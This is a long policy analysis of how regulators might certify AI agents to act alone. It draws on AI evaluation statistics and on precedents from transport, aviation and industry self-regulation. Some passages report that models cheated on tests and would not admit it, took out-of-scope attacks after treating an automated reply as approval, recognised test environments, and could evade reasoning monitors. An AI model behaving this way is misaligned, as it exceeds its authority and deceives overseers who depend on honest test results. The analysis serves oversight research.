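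In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST uses a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in benchmark scores comes from the difficulty of particular questions. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three question sets. It should help evaluators report the uncertainty in published accuracy figures more faithfully, but estimating accuracy on exam-style questions is much easier than estimating how often a system takes a rare unauthorised action.

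The inputs also change, especially when somebody is trying to make the agent fail. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 testers from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got past the protections on an OpenAI agent with an attack that worked about half the time. Suppose a purchasing agent handles honest invoices perfectly, but one invoice in 1,000 comes from a fraudster who succeeds half the time. The overall failure rate is one in 2,000, five times the limit, and a test on 30,000 honest invoices would have missed the problem. The fraudster can also raise that rate by sending more of the invoices that work.

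Updating a model can change its test results. In the test where GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours, models tried to take control of a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong defences. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. These results measure ability, not willingness to break rules, but a company that relied on Sol being unable to cross a boundary would have lost that assurance by installing the next model. If each new version needs its own 30,000 runs, a developer that updates its agent monthly needs 360,000 runs a year.

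Finally, an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. In a list of its research, AISI describes placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated test environment in April 2026. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. More runs do not solve this problem, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves when it suspects it is being watched.

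A model that recognises a simulation might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or break them because it infers that nobody can get hurt. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but as long as the model can tell them from real use, testers will not know which way to correct the result.

The count of failures is also uncertain, because testers may not notice them all. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit to it when asked. If a monitoring system misses half of all unauthorised actions, 30,000 runs in which it detects none support an upper limit of two in 10,000 on the rate of such actions, twice what the regulator wanted.

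Tests are, however, much better at showing that an agent is not ready than that it is. The Decoder reports AISI's cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Even at the lowest rate, the chance of 100 runs without cheating is about three in 10,000. A regulator could therefore justify refusing permission after an afternoon's testing, if someone checked for cheating.

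### How scoring changes the result

METR (2026) ran into the cheating problem in June, when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time). Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

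| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which seems right for a decision about permission, since that permission depends on the agent following the rules. It would be better still to report separately how often the agent finishes the task and how often it breaks a rule. The working group on P3777, IEEE's project on benchmarking agents, would have to settle how to count cheating before its pass marks meant much.

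METR thinks the prompts and exact task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories that ran the same tasks but worded the rules differently could therefore certify different agents.

Two tests of whether models exceed their authorised scope have ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite order. In AISI's September simulations, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's own test of whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

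Both results could be correct, because the tasks and conditions differed. But a buyer who saw only one of them would choose the wrong model for the other situation. A report of 0% also has to state the number of cases tested, since finding no failures in 100 cases rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

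Noise is a problem even for models that do not cheat much. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it cannot, and Opus 4.6 had solved several of the hardest ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models still did better at coding than at work that needs judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

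That difference matters for permission because an agent needs judgment to recognise when an action is serious enough to ask about. Whether an order came to less than $2,000 is easier to check automatically than whether the agent should have noticed something odd about the supplier.

A certifier would also need the right to publish a failure. METR, one of the organisations that Feng and colleagues suggest could issue autonomy certificates, tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

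### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues want to measure autonomy separately from capability, and they propose an *assisted evaluation* for this purpose. A person or another AI agent stands by as the user while the agent works through a set of tasks. The evaluator chooses a success threshold, T, and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The agent does the tasks with no help. If it reaches T on all of them, it is at level 5, where the user only observes.
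2. If it falls short, the user starts approving and rejecting actions, as at level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, as at level 3, and so on down the scale, logging every intervention.
4. The evaluator uses the log from the first successful round to assign a level.

An agent at level 1 would need five rounds. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

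The result depends partly on where the evaluator sets T. Imagine an agent that gets 85% of tasks right alone, 93% with approvals and 97% with advice as well:

| Success threshold T | Level assigned |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 95% | 3 |

The agent is the same in each row. If the developer then installed a better model and left every approval setting unchanged, the agent might reach 95% without help and move from level 3 to level 5. The evaluation would record a change in capability as a change in autonomy, even though Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can set the two independently.

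A more serious fault is that an agent can act entirely alone and still get a low level because it performs badly. Suppose a recruitment agent is fully autonomous by design. It rejects applicants without asking anyone, has no approval step and is right 60% of the time. With T at 90%, it fails the first round, and the later rounds cannot help much because it gives the user no way to intervene. The evaluator would have to assign it a low level or none. An employer who read "level 1" on its certificate might assume that a person was making the decisions.

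Feng and colleagues could answer that the log records both what the agent requests and what it needs to succeed. They do say that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests, and an agent that waits for an approval that never comes would correctly fail the first round. But the help an agent requests can differ from the help it needs, since an over-cautious agent asks unnecessarily and an over-confident one doesn't ask even when it needs help.

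Even counting requests for permission can mislead. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, whereas the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra completed the most attacks of the three models, but a count of requests would make it look the least autonomous. Feng and colleagues allow an AI agent to play the user, which could create the same problem in an assisted evaluation.

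A better test of designed autonomy would include actions that need approval in the agent's task. The evaluator would score whether the agent asks for approval, waits if nobody answers, and accepts a refusal, but not whether it finishes the task. An employer could still use the assisted evaluation to learn how much staff time an agent needs to reach a given standard of work.

The better test would have the same sample-size problem. A level 4 certificate would imply that the agent does not skip a required approval, and proving that it skips one in fewer than one in 10,000 runs would again take about 30,000 runs.

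### What NIST's draft covers

NIST has written the most relevant guidance on running such tests. It released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not seem to have published a final version. The guidance is voluntary and covers agents as well as language models.

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer runs and scores. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has three main parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is intended for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI systems, but NIST hopes that buyers will also benefit.

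DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, describes some of the practices. Evaluators can put unique sequences of characters, called canary strings, in their test files to check later whether a model saw the questions during training. They should report settings such as how much reasoning effort the model used. They should also set the same limit on the tokens (pieces of text) each agent can read and write, for example 500,000 weighted tokens, so that an agent cannot outperform others simply by using more computing power.

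These rules are sensible for comparing agents, but a budget that makes a comparison fair can be too small to show what an agent would do with more time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network used 73.1 million tokens. NIST may weight tokens differently from how AISI counts them, but a cap of 500,000 would have stopped the model near the beginning. An evaluator deciding whether to let an agent run for a week needs to test it with a week's budget.

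The draft is mainly about measuring what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that NIST also launched a testbed in July that uses sequestered data, test material that developers cannot see beforehand. Such data would make it harder for a developer to train an agent to pass the test.

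International guidance has a similar gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document in July (NAAIMES, 2026). It refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2, for the particular problems of testing agents, and it does not cover how to interpret results. A regulator could follow all of this guidance, measure a failure rate carefully, and still have no advice on whether the rate was low enough.

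### A safety case instead of one test

Supporters of standards can reply that no sensible standard would rest on a single test. A standard could require the developer to make a safety case, release the agent gradually and monitor it in use, much as UL 4600 requires a safety case from makers of autonomous vehicles instead of a set number of miles. Under AISI's definition, a safety case applies only "within a particular training or deployment context", so the developer has to show that this agent is safe in this bank, not that the model is safe in general.

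A safety case can reduce the amount of testing by combining safeguards. Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised payment in fewer than one in 100 runs, and a separate check misses fewer than one in 100 of those attempts. If the two fail independently, an unauthorised payment gets through in fewer than:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

A tester can support each claim with about 300 clean trials, or 600 in total, instead of 30,000. Her confidence that both claims hold is about 90%, slightly lower than for either one. The weak point is the assumption that the system and its check fail independently. If the check is another language model, one cleverly worded invoice might get past both. An invoice cannot change a supplier's bank details if the payment system has no command for doing so, and an engineer can confirm this mainly by reading the configuration.

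Configurations also contain mistakes. A security company helped with AISI's simulated network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it, but an error in its router still gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The safety case should therefore include an attempt to break each barrier as well as a diagram of it.

Monitoring adds evidence about real users and the current version that no test before release can supply. The practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October contain several requirements worth borrowing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should define each agent's permitted actions, try to defeat their own monitors, and have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms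 work.

OpenAI acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers instruct them to try. A monitor also helps only if it can stop an action in time or someone can reverse it afterwards.

With gradual release, the operator starts with small stakes and raises them as the agent's record grows. A bank could cap its agent at $20 per payment for the first 30,000 payments and check every one. If the agent was wrong once in 1,000 payments, it would misdirect about 30, and the bank would refund at most $600. The payments would be real, so the bank would not have to worry about whether a simulation was convincing. If all the payments were correct, the bank would have good evidence for a somewhat higher limit, as long as it did not change the model and the higher limit did not attract more fraudsters.

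The stages have to be long enough for people to check the results. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, but planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A popular agent could complete 30,000 runs in that time, but hardly anyone could examine them for rare failures.

Together, these kinds of evidence can support letting a particular version of an agent take capped, reversible actions under supervision that has itself passed a test. They offer much less support for allowing irreversible actions, which have no low-stakes first stage. A hospital cannot take back a wrong dose the way the bank can refund $20, so it would have good reason to keep requiring a pharmacist's approval no matter how clean the agent's record was.

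## Who decided which machines may act alone in transport

Public authorities let driverless taxis carry paying passengers long before any company had driven the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock estimated. They had to decide on incomplete evidence, as a regulator of AI agents would. Transport institutions have also long divided the work. Often one defined the terms, another set the test, and a third gave permission.

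### Six levels for cars

SAE International, an engineering society that writes voluntary standards for vehicles, published J3016 in 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and corrects the system |
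| 3 | Does all the driving within its operating domain | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operating domain and stops safely by itself if it has to | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3, where the person stops driving. A revision made with ISO emphasized this change by calling levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems", as Assembly Magazine reported, and reserving the term "automated driving systems" for levels 3 to 5.

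SAE International (2021) says that J3016 is meant to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and does not "impose requirements on" driving automation systems. A level 4 car is therefore not necessarily safer than a level 2 car, and J3016 does not entitle anyone to put either on the road. But SAE hoped lawmakers would use its terms to define what their laws covered.

Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* describes a 2016 federal policy that made manufacturers responsible for determining their system's automation level under SAE's definitions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, would review each classification and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further and required a permit to test vehicles at levels 3, 4 and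 5.

California's rule gave manufacturers a reason to describe their systems as level 2. Tesla told the department that its software for driving on city streets was level 2 because the driver had to keep watching the road. Its customers could therefore use the software without Tesla holding a permit for driverless cars. Uber had tried a similar argument in December 2016, before California adopted SAE's levels. It put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without a permit, arguing that a car with a person monitoring it was not autonomous. The department cancelled the registrations of 16 cars within about a week.

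SAE had no power over either company, but its vocabulary, though labeled "descriptive", came to determine who had to ask for permission. A law that required a permit only for AI agents at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale would have the same weakness, because a developer could add a perfunctory approval step and call the agent level 4.

### A safety case and a formula

UL 4600, which the standards arm of Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers the safety of autonomous products. J3016 offers no way to tell whether a level 4 car is safe. Under UL 4600, the manufacturer writes a safety case, starting with a claim such as "the car yields to pedestrians at night". It then argues for the claim and attaches evidence, which may include test results, design analysis and data from the road. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the manufacturer has to address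 each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The manufacturer also picks indicators that would show, once the car is in use, that one of its assumptions was wrong.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety and does not cover the ethics of deciding to release a product. An assessor can therefore find that a safety case is complete and well supported without anyone having decided how many injuries are acceptable.

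UN Regulation 157 sets detailed conditions under which a car may drive itself. Governments negotiated it in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation took effect in January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function. At first it allowed the function only up to 60 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023.

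The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened. When she needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand". If she doesn't respond, the car begins slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. An AI agent that relies on a person's approval needs a similar rule for when that person is unavailable.

Regulation 157 also specifies which collisions the car has to avoid. If another car cuts in at a lower speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid hitting it whenever:

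time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the speed at which the two cars are closing, and the time to collision is the gap between them divided by v. The fraction allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other enters its lane at 40 km/h. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, and the threshold is:

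5.56 ÷ 12 + 0.35 ≈ 0.81 seconds

At that closing speed, 0.81 seconds corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 metres. The system has to avoid the crash if the gap is larger, but regulators accept that a crash may be unavoidable if it is smaller.

Governments voted on the text that excuses a machine below 4.5 metres, although engineers could calculate how quickly a car can brake. National authorities gave the permission. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's system under Regulation 157 in December 2021. The German parliament had already changed the road traffic law in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away while such a system drove.

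### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation 157 covers only one function. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum voted for rules on automated driving systems in general, including cars without a driver. It put almost the same requirements into two texts because its members are parties to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement.

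Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the parties object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would block it. That many objections seems unlikely, since the parties that voted in June were unanimous, and UNECE told AFP it expected the rules to apply from January 2027.

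A manufacturer would have to do the following:

- show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver
- describe its operating domain, including the roads, speeds, weather and lighting it can handle
- run a safety management system, with audits, from development until after the cars are in use
- submit a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and trials on real roads
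- monitor the cars in use and report safety problems to the authorities
- fit a device that records safety data and protects it from tampering

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no numerical performance requirements in the draft. One provision is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the draft has no equivalent of the formula for cars that cut in. Japan's delegate told the forum that the rules depend more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

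The central benchmark, a competent and careful driver, also has no fixed definition. Under a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it defines such a driver, and no approach would count as better than another. The European AI Act similarly leaves "acceptable" risk undefined, but for vehicles an official has to accept or reject each manufacturer's answer before the car goes on sale, at least in countries that approve vehicles in advance.

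The officials may find that difficult. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that logs vehicle regulators' documents, lists a British paper from September that found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. A Japanese paper from October raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing a manoeuvre. Investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash, and they may have the same difficulty with many AI agents.

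Governments, like private standards bodies, were slow. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) puts the drafting at five years, and Canada's delegate traced the work back a decade. IEEE, a private body, took seven years to produce its fail-safe standard.

Governments had outside help in writing the rules, and NHTSA lists the car industry and international standards organisations among the contributors. OICA, which represents carmakers, and the TÜV Association, whose members sell testing and certification, now jointly provide the secretaries for a workshop on how to apply the rules. This resembles the industry involvement that critics of CEN and CENELEC object to, but here governments vote on the rules, and each one still decides what happens on its own roads.

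Countries are treating the UN rules on automated driving quite differently. Those that apply the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the rest. The 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, Canada and China, doesn't provide for mutual recognition. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is writing more detailed mandatory national standards for level 3 and 4 systems. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) explains that in Britain a manufacturer will also need authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Sidley expects the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

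### How California granted and withdrew permission

An authority can decide without an agreed test, as California did. Under the rules in force in 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company that wanted to charge passengers also needed a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

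Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, obtained these permits in stages. In June 2022 the commission let it charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, but only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to allow paid rides across the city at any hour, although the city's fire and transport departments objected. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation.

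On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response. A fail-safe standard could require this manoeuvre, and the car could carry it out as designed but still cause terrible harm because the system had misinterpreted the situation. An AI purchasing agent that tidies up its unfinished orders after a fault could do harm for the same reason.

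The department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video it first saw from Cruise ended before the car pulled over, and it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this, and a law firm it hired later reported that Cruise employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had trouble with the internet connection and did not describe what the video contained.

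The suspension took effect immediately, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. It never carried passengers without a driver in California again, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

No standards body could have imposed this suspension. If Cruise had held a certificate under UL 4600, UL could have withdrawn it, but the cars could have kept driving. The department had the power to suspend, but it depended on Cruise for the evidence, and 22 days passed between the crash and the suspension. A regulator of AI agents would likewise need its own access to the records.

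### Trains, aircraft and ships

Driverless metros were allowed to run before there was a standard for them. Passengers in Lille have ridden trains with no staff on board since 1983, but IEC did not publish the first part of IEC 62290, which defines grades of automation for urban railways, until 2006. At grade 1, a driver runs the train with automatic protection against some errors. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver stays in the cab. Grade 3 trains have an attendant on board but no driver, and grade 4 trains need no staff on board.

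A related standard, IEC 62267, sets safety requirements for the last two grades. It covers hazards such as people on the track, which many operators address with platform screens and doors. The IEC does not authorise lines to carry passengers. In France, the prefect, who represents the national government, does this after a state safety service has examined the metro.

Lille is evidence that officials can sensibly give permission before there are agreed definitions. Those in Lille had one system on one closed track and could examine it directly. Shared definitions became more useful as other cities bought trains from several manufacturers.

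Aviation has the tidiest division of labour. US regulators require that a failure which could destroy an aircraft be "extremely improbable", and their guidance interprets this as about one in a billion flight hours. RTCA, a private non-profit, publishes DO-178C, which sets out how to develop and check the software. The effort depends on how bad a failure would be:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
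|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At level A of DO-178C, engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, they test it once with both conditions true, then twice more with a different condition false each time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, so a manufacturer may propose another. Critics of standards bodies want a similar arrangement for agents, with a public threshold and a private method.

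The Boeing 737 MAX shows how decisions about which machines may act alone can go wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

MCAS did what its specification required, so more testing against that specification would not have helped. Boeing's error came earlier, when it judged how serious a failure would be. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds, and it did not classify the failure as catastrophic. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and described the result as catastrophic.

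The FAA delegates much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that several of these employees at Boeing had known about the simulator result, and it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. An international panel of aviation regulators had found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

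A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020, reporting that the system was effective and had contributed to a good safety record. This view had some merit, because the FAA could not employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft. Congress kept delegation in a law it passed that December, but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and gave those employees more protection from pressure. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and it inspected each one itself until 2025.

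An AI regulator would face a similar shortage of staff and would probably rely on the laboratories' own engineers. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should at least decide for itself how serious a failure would be, because that decision determines how much of the remaining work is checked.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency whose members are governments, sets the rules for ships. In May 2026 it adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. Member states will try it out first, and the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that would take effect in January 2032. The work began with a review in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), so binding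 rules will have taken about 14 years if the IMO keeps to this schedule.

The IMO calls a ship autonomous if its makers designed and verified its technology to control actions without a person intervening. Its code lets the machine act alone, but the ship still has a master, who keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from an office on land.

The country where an owner registers a ship gives it permission to sail, often after having a private classification society inspect it. Owners can choose the country, and some choose one with undemanding rules. Developers of AI agents could do the same if each country licensed agents and accepted the others' licences.

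### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who defined the terms | Who set the test | Who gave permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping | SAE for the levels; governments for the function | Governments, through the UN | National approval authorities |
| Cruise in California | SAE, through state rules | No fixed test; Cruise supplied evidence for state agencies to review | Two state agencies |
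| Driverless metros | IEC, after the first lines opened | IEC and national authorities | Public safety authorities |
| Aircraft software | Regulators for the severity of failures | Regulators for the threshold; RTCA for the method | The FAA, partly through manufacturers' employees |
| Autonomous cargo ships | Governments, through the IMO | Governments, through the IMO | The country of registration |

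In every row of the table, a public authority granted or withheld permission, and engineering bodies wrote much of what the authority relied on. SAE, UL, IEC and RTCA had the expertise to judge a system, but none tried to license one. Although the UN and IMO are international bodies, governments vote on their rules and then apply them in their own countries.

The main exception is the United States, where manufacturers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal safety standards. Those standards barely cover automated driving, so no federal official has to approve a car's ability to drive itself before it goes on sale. Some states added few requirements of their own. In 2017, Texas passed a law that let companies run driverless cars without a state permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. The state did not require authorisation for commercial driverless services until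 it passed another law in 2025.

In effect, Texas let each company decide when its cars were ready. But the legislature had voted for that, and voters could see who was responsible. Companies that run AI agents today also decide for themselves, but in most cases no legislature has considered whether they should.

### How far agents resemble vehicles

Most of these systems have a boundary that an inspector can find. A metro train cannot leave its track, and the conditions on Cruise's first paid rides fit in one sentence. The furniture maker's purchasing agent has nearly as clear limits. But an agent with a web browser and permission to write code can reach systems its operator never thought about, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

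Harm is also easier to count on the road. People notice crashes, police and insurers record them, and a regulator can compare a robotaxi with millions of human drivers doing the same job. Researchers can also look for warning signs. A paper that the European Commission submitted to the UN group in October, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of some of these signs on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

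Nobody has a comparable record for agents. A misdirected payment is easy to count once the customer complains, but a tenant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. There is also no obvious human benchmark for an agent that reads 400 documents overnight and then rewrites a database. Even for driving, which examiners have been assessing for a century, UNECE's members have trouble defining a competent and careful driver.

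The difference that matters most is that states already had authority over cars. They licensed drivers and registered cars long before any car drove itself, so California already had an office with legal powers and registrations it could revoke. It could stop Uber's test in 2016 because a car needs a valid registration to use the road. An AI agent needs no registration and can run on rented computers in another country. If one supplier cuts it off, its operator can often start a copy elsewhere within minutes.

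Some agents come under an existing authority. A financial regulator supervises the bank whose agent makes payments, and a medicines regulator or professional body already helps decide who may prescribe. Limits and errors are fairly clear in both settings, so the comparison with vehicles works well. It works badly for a general-purpose agent that books travel and also edits a company's software, because no regulator is responsible for both. A legislature would have to give that responsibility to an existing agency or create a new one.

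Vehicle regulators now face two problems that AI agents have from the start. One arises when a separate company supplies the driving system. British officials have considered letting a company that makes only the driving system get it approved separately from the car, so that the same assessment isn't repeated for every car model. They warned that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that it could be unclear who was legally responsible. A bank that builds its agent on a rented language model is in much the same position as the carmaker.

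The other problem is software updates. In October the Netherlands proposed checking how a manufacturer manages its AI instead of testing and approving every new version of a model. The proposal draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission had rejected for the AI Act. This approach would save a lot of work, but an authority that approved the manufacturer's procedures might not know that the system on the road no longer behaves like the one it examined.

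## Whether organisations follow voluntary standards when it costs them

Most AI agents need no licence, so a standard on when they may act alone would depend largely on companies choosing to follow it. Following it would often cost them money. The clerks who check the bank agent's payments, for example, cost the bank $30,000 a month.

The popularity of a standard is poor evidence that it changes anything. Hundreds of thousands of organisations hold ISO 14001 certificates, which shows they will pay for a certificate but doesn't show that they pollute less after getting one. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of voluntary schemes by comparing companies that take part with companies that don't.

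### How the choice to join can mislead

Suppose 100 well-run factories each release 10 tonnes of pollution a year and 100 badly run ones each release 30. A voluntary scheme attracts 80 of the well-run factories and 20 of the badly run ones, and none of them changes anything after joining. Average releases are:

members: (80 × 10 + 20 × 30) ÷ 100 = 14 tonnes

non-members: (20 × 10 + 80 × 30) ÷ 100 = 26 tonnes

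Anyone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that the scheme cut pollution almost in half. Such a comparison can also make a useful scheme look harmful if badly run factories join to improve their image. Researchers therefore have to estimate what members would have done outside the scheme, which nobody can observe.

### A chemical industry scheme without penalties

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's trade association required members to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

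The codes set no limits on pollution. One of them required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

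King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that companies must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each sector and year, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would emit, and calculated:

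relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for that size and sector

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, to allow for lasting differences that the data did not capture. The gap in improvement was then no longer statistically significant. This comparison relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it is a weak test of what happened to the founding members. King and Lenox do not claim that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not make its members improve faster.

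Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if the scheme had not contributed to it.

The members' slow progress may have other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Responsible Care may also have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies that stayed out, and those companies improved faster after 1990 than before.

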